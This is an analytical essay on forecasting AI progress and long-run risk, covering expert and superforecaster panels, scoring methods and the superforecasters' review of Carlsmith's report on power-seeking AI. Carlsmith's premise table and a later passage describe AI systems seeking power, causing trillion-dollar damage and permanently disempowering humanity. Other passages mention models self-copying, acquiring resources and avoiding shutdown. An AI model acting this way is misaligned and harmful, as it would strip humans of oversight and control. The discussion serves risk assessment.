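The second example involves a much better-known trend, the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. METR measures this length in hours of expert human work. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

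The median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, implies doubling about every seven months, which is almost exactly the long-run trend METR had estimated in March 2025. But the data already showed a faster trend. METR had also reported in March that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling about every four months, and its later updates confirmed a faster rate. Doubling every four months would take the record past six hours by the end of 2026.

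The institute chose to highlight these two examples, so they don't show how accurate the panel is on average. But they make it unlikely that a short horizon or a good graph is enough to keep a crowd's forecasts accurate when the pace of progress changes.

The evidence that knowing the field improves forecasts is the weakest. Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but the two groups tied overall, and the recruitment problem makes even the AI result hard to interpret. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher FrontierMath scores than other respondents did. They were slightly less accurate across the benchmarks, though the difference could easily be luck.

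Murphy and colleagues found that the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the expert panel gave similar answers. Their biases about AI would have been much the same, perhaps because they all read the same news about it, so recruiting from several professions would have done little to cancel those biases out.

Nobody has varied horizon, data and knowledge separately, so this ranking is tentative. The panel may eventually help separate their effects, because its members often forecast the same quantity for 2027, 2030 and 2040. If their errors grow steadily with the horizon, compounding is probably the cause. If the 2027 forecasts are already very inaccurate, the members misunderstood the present.

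### What the panel said about the Millennium problems

The panel's forecast for the Millennium problems is harder to judge, because the question depended on both AI progress and a prize committee's procedures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, collected in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

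People with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's remark about being close to a solution. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because answers can be checked. They expected ordinary improvements in language models to be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human partners.

People with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem "can consume entire careers without a solution". They thought a solution would require new concepts, which AI had shown little sign of inventing. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Many also cited the prize's two-year wait, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible.

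The median of 10% for 2027 suggests that many panelists had not read the rules as closely as Dan Mayland, who gave 2%. To count by 2027, a solution had to appear within about three and a half months of the survey's closing date, and the institute had to accept it as soon as the two-year waiting period ended.

Under these rules, a forecast for 2030 is the probability that AI produces a published solution by the end of 2028, multiplied by the probability that the Clay Institute then recognises it by the end of 2030. Forecasters can therefore give the same answer while holding very different beliefs about the two steps.

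| Chance of an AI solution in time | Chance the institute then recognises it in time | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |

The first row describes someone who doubts AI, and the last describes someone who expects a solution soon but remembers that the prize for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after the proof. A panelist who overlooked the rules might also say 20%, meaning only that AI had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem by 2030.

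The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, two months after OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, nearly settles the first column but leaves the second open. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the institute could recognise it from mid-2029, 18 months before the deadline. If recognition took as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, it would come in 2034. Mathematicians may accept the new proof much faster because a computer has checked every step, but the question could still resolve as "no".

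The proof therefore counts against someone in the first row of the table and in favour of someone in the last, although both said 20%. It is also only weak evidence for Mayland's 40% over the median. His probability was twice the median, so even a "yes" resolution would shift the odds in his favour by just a factor of two. He had said he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it, and he put 80% on a solution by 2040.

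The panel's timing is easier to assess than its 20% estimate. If the yearly chance of success was constant between 2030 and 2040, the medians imply an even chance of recognition by late 2037. With the minimum two-year wait before recognition, the solution would come around late 2035; with a seven-year wait, it would come around late 2030. The first solutions came four to nine years before those dates. As with the tournament's AI questions, the crowd expected the milestone too late, though a sizeable minority did not.

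Another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), mostly avoids the problem of timing because it asks forecasters who will solve the next problem, not when. Late in 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance that it would be AI at 38%. The other 62% covered human mathematicians and perhaps the chance that nobody would solve one before the question's deadline. Within a year, AI had produced solutions to two. Caution about the two-year wait can't explain the crowd's low number. However, Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so people may disagree about whether to credit the AI.

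### A forecast for 2030 that events overtook in 2026

FrontierMath gives a cleaner test of the panel, because a computer marks the answers and the best score can only go up. Its problems fall into four tiers of difficulty. The panel's question covered Tiers 1–3, whose problems might take a doctoral student several days. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI's best score to reach 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%.

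By the end of 2025, progress was already outpacing the median forecast. The best score in AI Digest's survey had risen about 17 points that year, from 24% to 40.7%. It would have had to slow to about seven points a year to finish at only 75% in 2030.

In autumn 2025, some panelists with low forecasts pointed out that AI could solve fewer than a tenth of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The panel had forecast scores on the easier tiers, but a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems would almost certainly score above 75% on those, and probably above 90%. The experts' median for 2030 was therefore too low by autumn 2026, and the nearly perfect score that 23% of them expected had probably come four years early.

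Readers who saw only the median would not have known that nearly a quarter of the specialists expected the test to be obsolete by 2030. Murphy and colleagues calculate that, across the panel's questions, about half of the total uncertainty came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own doubts. When experts disagree this much, the full spread of forecasts is more useful than the median to readers such as a school or a research funder.

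The panel's forecasts of AI's effect on society have risen slightly. In April and May 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the first survey for the first time, asking where AI's effect on society by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered their forecast by more than one level.

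The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. The change fits the finding that good forecasters keep revising as news arrives, and it is a reason not to treat their earlier caution about AI as permanent.

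Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts for artificial general intelligence. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The organisers defined it as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation. The question resolves when more than half of the panel's members agree that such a system exists, so forecasters have to predict both the technology and when most of the panel will recognise it.

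## Questions whose answer comes too late or never

In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about disasters by 2100, and nobody who has to act on those forecasts can wait for the outcome. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
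|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But a commenter on the results quotes a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war for the experts and 0.074% for the superforecasters, so even there the experts' estimate was about seven times as high.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help anyone choose between the experts' 6% forecast of human extinction by then and the superforecasters' 1%. Both forecasts made survival very likely, so if humanity survives, someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should become only 51% confident in the superforecasters' forecast. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the two. Choosing between them therefore requires some substitute for a track record.

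### Months of exchange

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much, so even a long discussion may not produce agreement that could substitute for a known outcome. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation.

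Another possibility is that people hardly argued. One participant wrote afterwards that "barely any arguing happened, at least in my subgroup", and that the estimates took much less effort than outsiders assumed. If that was typical, the tournament provides little evidence about whether good arguments can change minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and says they understood each other's arguments by the end. The concerned group began with a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.1%. The study's abstract gives 20% and 0.12%, presumably the forecasts after discussion. If so, the gap between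 the groups narrowed by about 8% in log odds.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast for 2100 would become if it happened. On average, the answer to the best of these questions would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they should lower their forecast to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen. They were therefore 99% confident that the answer would barely change their forecast by 2030.

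The two sides agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Very bad outcomes included some short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being. Much of their dispute was about when the danger would come, and a question that resolves by 2030 can provide only a little evidence about the rest of the century.

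### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. After 38 of those questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't rule out a real relationship. A score on 38 questions measures skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.2. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and should measure skill better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance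 and the experts 9%.

However, even a strong correlation would show only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100. To find out whether their skill extends to forecasts that far ahead, we need old long-range forecasts that have since resolved, and few are usable. Open Philanthropy notes that many were too imprecise to score, and that the information needed to check others may be missing or unreliable.

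Philip Tetlock had kept some long-range forecasts that were precise enough to score. Alongside his long study of expert judgment, he asked groups in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and where borders would change or regions break away. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers after the last ones resolved in 2022. The first group had only 13 forecasters and the second had 34, and they spent roughly a minute on each country.

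| Average Brier score, all horizons | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists' average score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but they remained more accurate than the other forecasters. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which is known only in hindsight. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders, where everyone's accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions. Averaging the forecasts helped most at 25 years.

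This is some evidence that knowledge useful over five years can still be useful over 25. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly acquired nuclear weapons during the period, so the specialists' lead depends on a few events. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. If the risk is *f* each year and the years are independent, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. Solving for *f* gives the yearly risk that each forecast implies.

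| Period | Specialists | Yearly risk implied | Others | Yearly risk implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists had the better record, but it can't help anyone choose between the two groups' forecasts for the century, because those are almost the same. In the 2022 tournament, the groups disagreed widely about the long run but were about equally accurate in the short run, so their records couldn't help anyone choose either.

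Even when the outcome is unknown, we can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. In the table, the non-specialists' averages imply a risk of 1.4% a year for the first decade and only 0.4% a year for the next 15 years. They probably didn't adjust enough for the longer period, though they may have had a reason to expect such a fall. This check can expose careless numbers, but it won't catch forecasts that are consistent with each other but wrong.

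A different outcome on one question could also have reversed the ranking. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on that question would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73.

### Paying people to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for agreeing with other skilled people who have worked independently. The method has four steps:

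1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Team members research the question, discuss it among themselves and give individual forecasts.
3. The organiser finds each team's median.
4. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the *other* team's median, measured by the squared difference.

If both teams are careful, each can best guess the other's answer by working out the correct answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten article, calls the correct answer a Schelling point, the choice people settle on when they have to coordinate without communicating.

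The method rewards accuracy only if the other team is roughly right. Suppose that team's five members put the chance of a new kind of disaster at 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, for a median of 4%. On the first team, Ann says 5% and Ben says 20%. Ann's penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, and Ben's is 0.16², or 0.0256. If the right answer is 20%, Ben's penalty is still 256 times Ann's, because the method rewards forecasters for sharing the other team's mistake.

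Ben may see this coming and change his answer. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight *α*, and about the prize, with weight *π*. The forecast that suits them best is:

**(*α* × own estimate of the truth + *π* × expected answer of the others)/(*α* + *π*)**

If Ben believes 20%, expects the others to say 4% and cares three times as much about the prize, he will report 8%. The organiser then loses most of the dissent that might have exposed the error.

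Karger and colleagues reply that people have no reason to expect a biased answer from a team with a strong record. That is reasonable when the questions resemble those the team built its record on. But in 2022 superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI result that arrived within three years. Anyone who expected fast AI progress at the time had good reason to predict that the other team's forecast would be too low.

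Forecasters may also skip the research. In the researchers' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if all three agree. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

Bob and Charlie no longer benefit from being lazy if they know that at least one person always works hard, and if everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The second assumption looks doubtful for AI risk, where 22 people disagreed almost as much after 50 to 100 hours of work as they had before.

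Someone who finds rare evidence might also ignore it if the other team is unlikely to know about it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a person who finds it still has to persuade the team in order to move the median.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked online participants ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three ways of winning a prize.

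| How people could win | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being accurate | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Matching a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |

The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, of people's whole range of uncertainty, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching. So paying people to predict skilled forecasters can motivate them almost as well as paying them to predict the world. But the panel was good at these questions, with a median error score of −0.87, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

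The second study, in August 2020, used questions that would never resolve. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They ranked bans on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, as a later study of European regions did. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found weak evidence for such orders.

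The forecasters agreed about which policies would work best, but their forecasts of deaths without any new policy, which did resolve, were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Nineteen of the participants completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven said the difference was typically about 15%.

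The existential risk tournament also paid bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This is only weak evidence that the worried participants were wrong about AI. People often assume that others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the majority's can predict others' forecasts more easily.

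In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend measuring how well forecasters predict other people's judgments, in addition to their ordinary accuracy. That is safer than treating agreement as a substitute for accuracy.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, uses people's predictions of one another's answers to look for cases where the majority is wrong. In 2017 he and two colleagues published a rule that picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

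One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes and expect 85% of the group to agree. The other 40 know the right answer, but they expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share |
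|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 79% |
| No | 40% | 21% |

"No" loses the vote but is nearly twice as popular as people predicted, so the rule picks it. The rule works here because people who know the truth can predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't realise that so many others know better. The researchers also tested the rule on subjects such as general knowledge and diagnosing skin lesions, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

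Prelec's earlier *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) uses the same idea to score individuals. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* scores:

**ln(*xₖ*/*yₖ*) + Σⱼ *xⱼ* ln(*pⱼ*/*xⱼ*)**

Here *xₖ* is the share who gave answer *k*, *yₖ* is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and *pⱼ* is the person's own prediction of the share who gave answer *j*. The first part rewards a surprisingly popular answer, and the second rewards an accurate prediction of the shares.

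| Score in the example | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.27 | 0.70 |
| For the prediction | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Total | −0.45 | 0.68 |

Prelec showed that under this method, if everyone else answers honestly, a person's best strategy is to answer honestly too. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differ only in the evidence they have since seen. It also assumes that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else's opinions. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made online survey answers more honest, though honest answers can still be wrong.

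These assumptions fit a question about state capitals much better than one about human extinction. Experts and superforecasters seem to start with different views of how fragile the world is, and no one knows whether humanity will go extinct the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

An eccentric minority can also look like an informed one. Suppose 10% of a group are convinced that a new technology will destroy humanity within a decade, and they expect 20% of the group to agree. If everyone else expects only 3% to agree, the average prediction is 4.7%. The belief is about twice as popular as predicted, so the rule picks it whether or not the minority has any evidence. When an answer is surprisingly popular, an organiser could still ask its supporters what they know.

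### Forecasting what an investigator will conclude

Forecasts can also be scored against the conclusion of a long investigation instead of the actual outcome. The organiser lists questions, asks a crowd to predict what a trusted researcher would conclude about each, then has the researcher investigate a few chosen at random, without seeing the predictions. The organiser pays the forecasters according to how close they came to the researcher's conclusions. Because nobody knows in advance which questions the researcher will investigate, forecasters have a reason to make an effort on all of them.

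In a 2019 experiment, Jacob Lagerros, Ben Goldhaber, Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tried forecasting a researcher's conclusions about the Industrial Revolution, including whether Britain's laws had favoured industry more than continental Europe's. A small group recruited from the effective altruism and rationality communities predicted the researcher's judgments well and did better than paid online workers. The organisers hoped such a crowd could cover many more questions than one researcher could.

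This arrangement judges the crowd's predictions against deep reports. Suppose a sponsor has 100 questions and each takes a researcher a week to investigate. The researcher can investigate ten of them to see how closely the crowd matches the reports. If it comes close, the sponsor can use the crowd's predictions for the other 90 and save 90 weeks of work.

But the crowd learns to predict the researcher, including any bias. In the earlier comparison of thirty forecasters with one analyst, the analyst had a bias of 0.3 in log odds and noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. A crowd that knew this analyst's habits perfectly could predict the average conclusion but not the noise. Its expected squared error would be 0.64 against the analyst's report but only 0.09 against the truth, while the report's own error against the truth would be 0.73. Scoring the crowd against the report would therefore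 overstate its error and never reveal the bias.

In September 1962, a crowd paid to predict the official intelligence estimate on Cuba would have done well by saying that the Soviets would probably not install missiles there. A sponsor can reduce the risk of rewarding a crowd for matching a wrong answer by having two researchers with different approaches separately investigate some of the same questions. If the researchers often disagree, the crowd's success at predicting one of them is much weaker evidence that the crowd is right.

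### When a vote share looks like a probability

Asking people to predict a later judgment also makes the results easy to misreport. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its members and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The report first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

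In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that these are different quantities. An election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and still give the candidate a 90% chance of winning. To adapt titotal's figures, suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will say it did, and if it doesn't, 20% will still say it did.

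| What the organiser asks | The panelist's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is it that most panelists will say progress was rapid? | 23% |
| What share will say so? (scored by squared error) | 36% |
| What share will say so? (scored by absolute error) | 20% |

The survey used squared error. With these assumptions about the panel, someone who understood the question and answered 23% would have believed that the chance of rapid progress was about 4%. But panelists who misread the question may have given their own probability instead. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so, and the description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end. The published average could therefore mix answers to different questions.

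The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem. It defended asking about the panel because people may never agree on which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that a stubborn person's prediction of what other experts will say can be useful even if that person's own opinion isn't. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal accepts that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

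Wording can distort an answer even when nobody misunderstands the question. A commenter on the existential risk tournament points out that when the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Even a tenfold effect would be larger than the sixfold gap between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%.

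titotal recommends asking panel members directly how likely each scenario is, then separately how the panel will vote. The organisers could score the vote predictions in 2030, and readers would have the members' probabilities without having to infer them from a predicted vote.

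## Which format produces better concepts and arguments

When nobody will ever score an answer, readers have to judge it by the reasoning behind it. A bare "5% chance of catastrophe by 2070" gives them little to judge. If an analyst breaks the claim into named steps, two people who disagree can find the step they disagree on and look for evidence about it. Readers can also replace a faulty part of the analysis and keep the rest, as others did with the growth rates in Cotra's model, but they can't do this with a median forecast given without reasoning.

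### Six premises and 21 reviewers

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a rare case of an in-depth report that a forecasting crowd went through step by step. It is about AI systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems will cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys most of the value of humanity's future, whether or not everyone dies.

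He split the claim into six premises. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

Good Judgment later recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report, according to Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where some other superforecasters joined them. Carlsmith gives the medians of their final answers from May 2023. Each running total below is the product of the numbers in its column up to that row.

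| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
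| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' final total was 0.2%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%, but they gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did and thought it twice as likely that all three were true. The two forecasts were still close on whether AI would do a trillion dollars of damage. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the difference between the totals comes from the fifth premise, that a failure on that scale would lead to a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith put the chance of this at two in five, and the superforecasters put it at one in twenty.

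So the two sides would learn more from smaller failures, such as an AI system acquiring money or access that nobody meant it to have. They could see how quickly people notice, whether people can stop it, and whether the same thing happens again at another company. They would gain little from arguing about how fast AI is advancing.

The sixth premise is different because Carlsmith considers it largely a matter of ethics. Someone might think that a future run by AI systems could still be good, and a strong forecasting record doesn't give anyone special authority on that question. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises their overall estimate from 0.2% to 0.5%.

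The reviews also revealed that "strategic awareness", a term in Carlsmith's description of the systems, could mean two things, and one superforecaster gave a different forecast for each. A crowd that was asked only for the final probability would probably never have discovered this ambiguity.

### Why the medians don't multiply to 1%

The superforecasters' direct answer for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly, as in this invented example with three forecasters and two steps.

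| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cleo | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The medians of the two steps multiply to 4%, but the median forecast for both steps together is 18%. Ann and Ben are both fairly worried, but about different steps, so each is outvoted on the step they worry about. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be too high. An organiser should therefore take the median of each person's own total, and use the medians of the steps only to see where people disagree.

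The wording of the question also mattered. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters' median estimates were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. That should be higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's scenario by 2070, since it covers another 130 years and doesn't require his exact chain of events. But Carlsmith questions whether the definitions differ enough to explain why the same people gave his kind of system an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI only 40%.

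### Do many steps make a forecast too low?

Some critics think that splitting a claim into many steps biases the answer downwards, which they call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters about it. Carlsmith describes two ways this bias could happen.

People may avoid probabilities that sound overconfident. If each of six steps has a 95% chance, the whole chain has a 74% chance. Someone who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 26%.

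They may also forget, when estimating each step, to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, there is an 80% chance of a major failure, and an 80% chance that humans lose power after one. If it isn't, both chances are 10%. The overall chance of a major failure is then 45%. If one happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance that humans then lose power rises to 72%, and the chance of both is about 32%. Someone who estimates the second step without assuming the failure would give it 45% too, and get about 20% for both.

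The superforecasters' 5% on the fifth premise could reflect this mistake. If the first four premises are true, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage against their developers' wishes, and 5% is a low chance of things getting much worse. But a disaster that large might make governments act, and a forecaster who expects that could reasonably say 5%.

The format doesn't always lead to a low estimate. An earlier reviewer who worked through the same six premises reached 30%, mainly by giving higher probabilities to the third, fourth and fifth. The direct answer of 1% is also still well below Carlsmith's 5%, so the many steps can't explain the whole disagreement. And people who estimate the whole chain at once may make the opposite mistake and guess too high, because a vivid story can seem likely when they haven't noticed how many things must happen for it to come true.

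A sponsor can test for the bias by having reviewers break down the good outcome too. They would list the steps by which the world reaches a point where nobody is likely to deploy a dangerous system, then multiply the probabilities of those steps. If the catastrophe gets 5% and the good outcome 35%, the remaining 60% must come from futures that neither list covers or from probabilities that are too low.

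### How far should Carlsmith have moved?

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after the reviews. He found the reviewers' written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on long-run questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

He accepts that he had to lower his estimate a little. If a higher number from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, a lower one has to reduce it, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose he had been 80% sure that their number would be lower than his, and that a higher number would have moved him from 5% to 10%. To be consistent, he should then drop to 3.75% if their number is lower.

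The case for moving further toward the forecasters' numbers starts from Carlsmith's concession that much of forecasting lies in deciding how much weight to give each consideration. Good forecasters may have their greatest advantage here, even though these judgments are hard to explain in an essay. If so, unpersuasive reviews are only weak evidence against the numbers, just as investors don't dismiss a market price because it comes without an argument.

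But superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress in 2022. They gave the first premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so the error doesn't show there. It could still affect their answer to the fifth, since people who underestimate what AI will be able to do will also underestimate how hard it would be to stop.

With separate premises, Carlsmith can defer to the superforecasters on some points and not on others. If he adopted their figures for the first three premises, kept his own for the fourth and sixth, and used the midpoint in log odds for the fifth, about 16%, his total would be 4.1%, hardly lower than before. Taking the midpoint in log odds between the two totals would give 2.3%. The first approach seems better because it also uses the superforecasters' higher numbers on some premises, which their total doesn't show.

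### Reports written by groups

Carlsmith built the framework that the crowd tested. In 2017, IARPA launched CREATE, a programme to study whether groups can also write good analysis. GCN (2017) reported that it was meant to help analysts explain why they had made a judgment, why they had rejected plausible alternatives and what they still didn't know. According to *Co-Arg* (2018), four university teams built systems for this.

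The University of Melbourne's system was called SWARM. Tim van Gelder, who co-led the project, was trying to replace the usual procedure, in which one analyst writes a draft and colleagues comment on it. In University of Melbourne's *Crowd power makes sense of the unfathomable*, he objects that this builds most reports around one person's perspective. *Better Together* describes how SWARM worked:

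1. Members of a team write their own analyses of the problem.
2. They comment on one another's work and revise their own.
3. They rate the analyses from 0 to 100.
4. The analysis with the highest average becomes the template for the team's report, which they edit and submit.

Teams had five to 50 members, but according to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, a core group did most of the analysis while others reviewed drafts, found sources or edited. The teams were more like several investigators with helpers than a crowd of quick forecasters.

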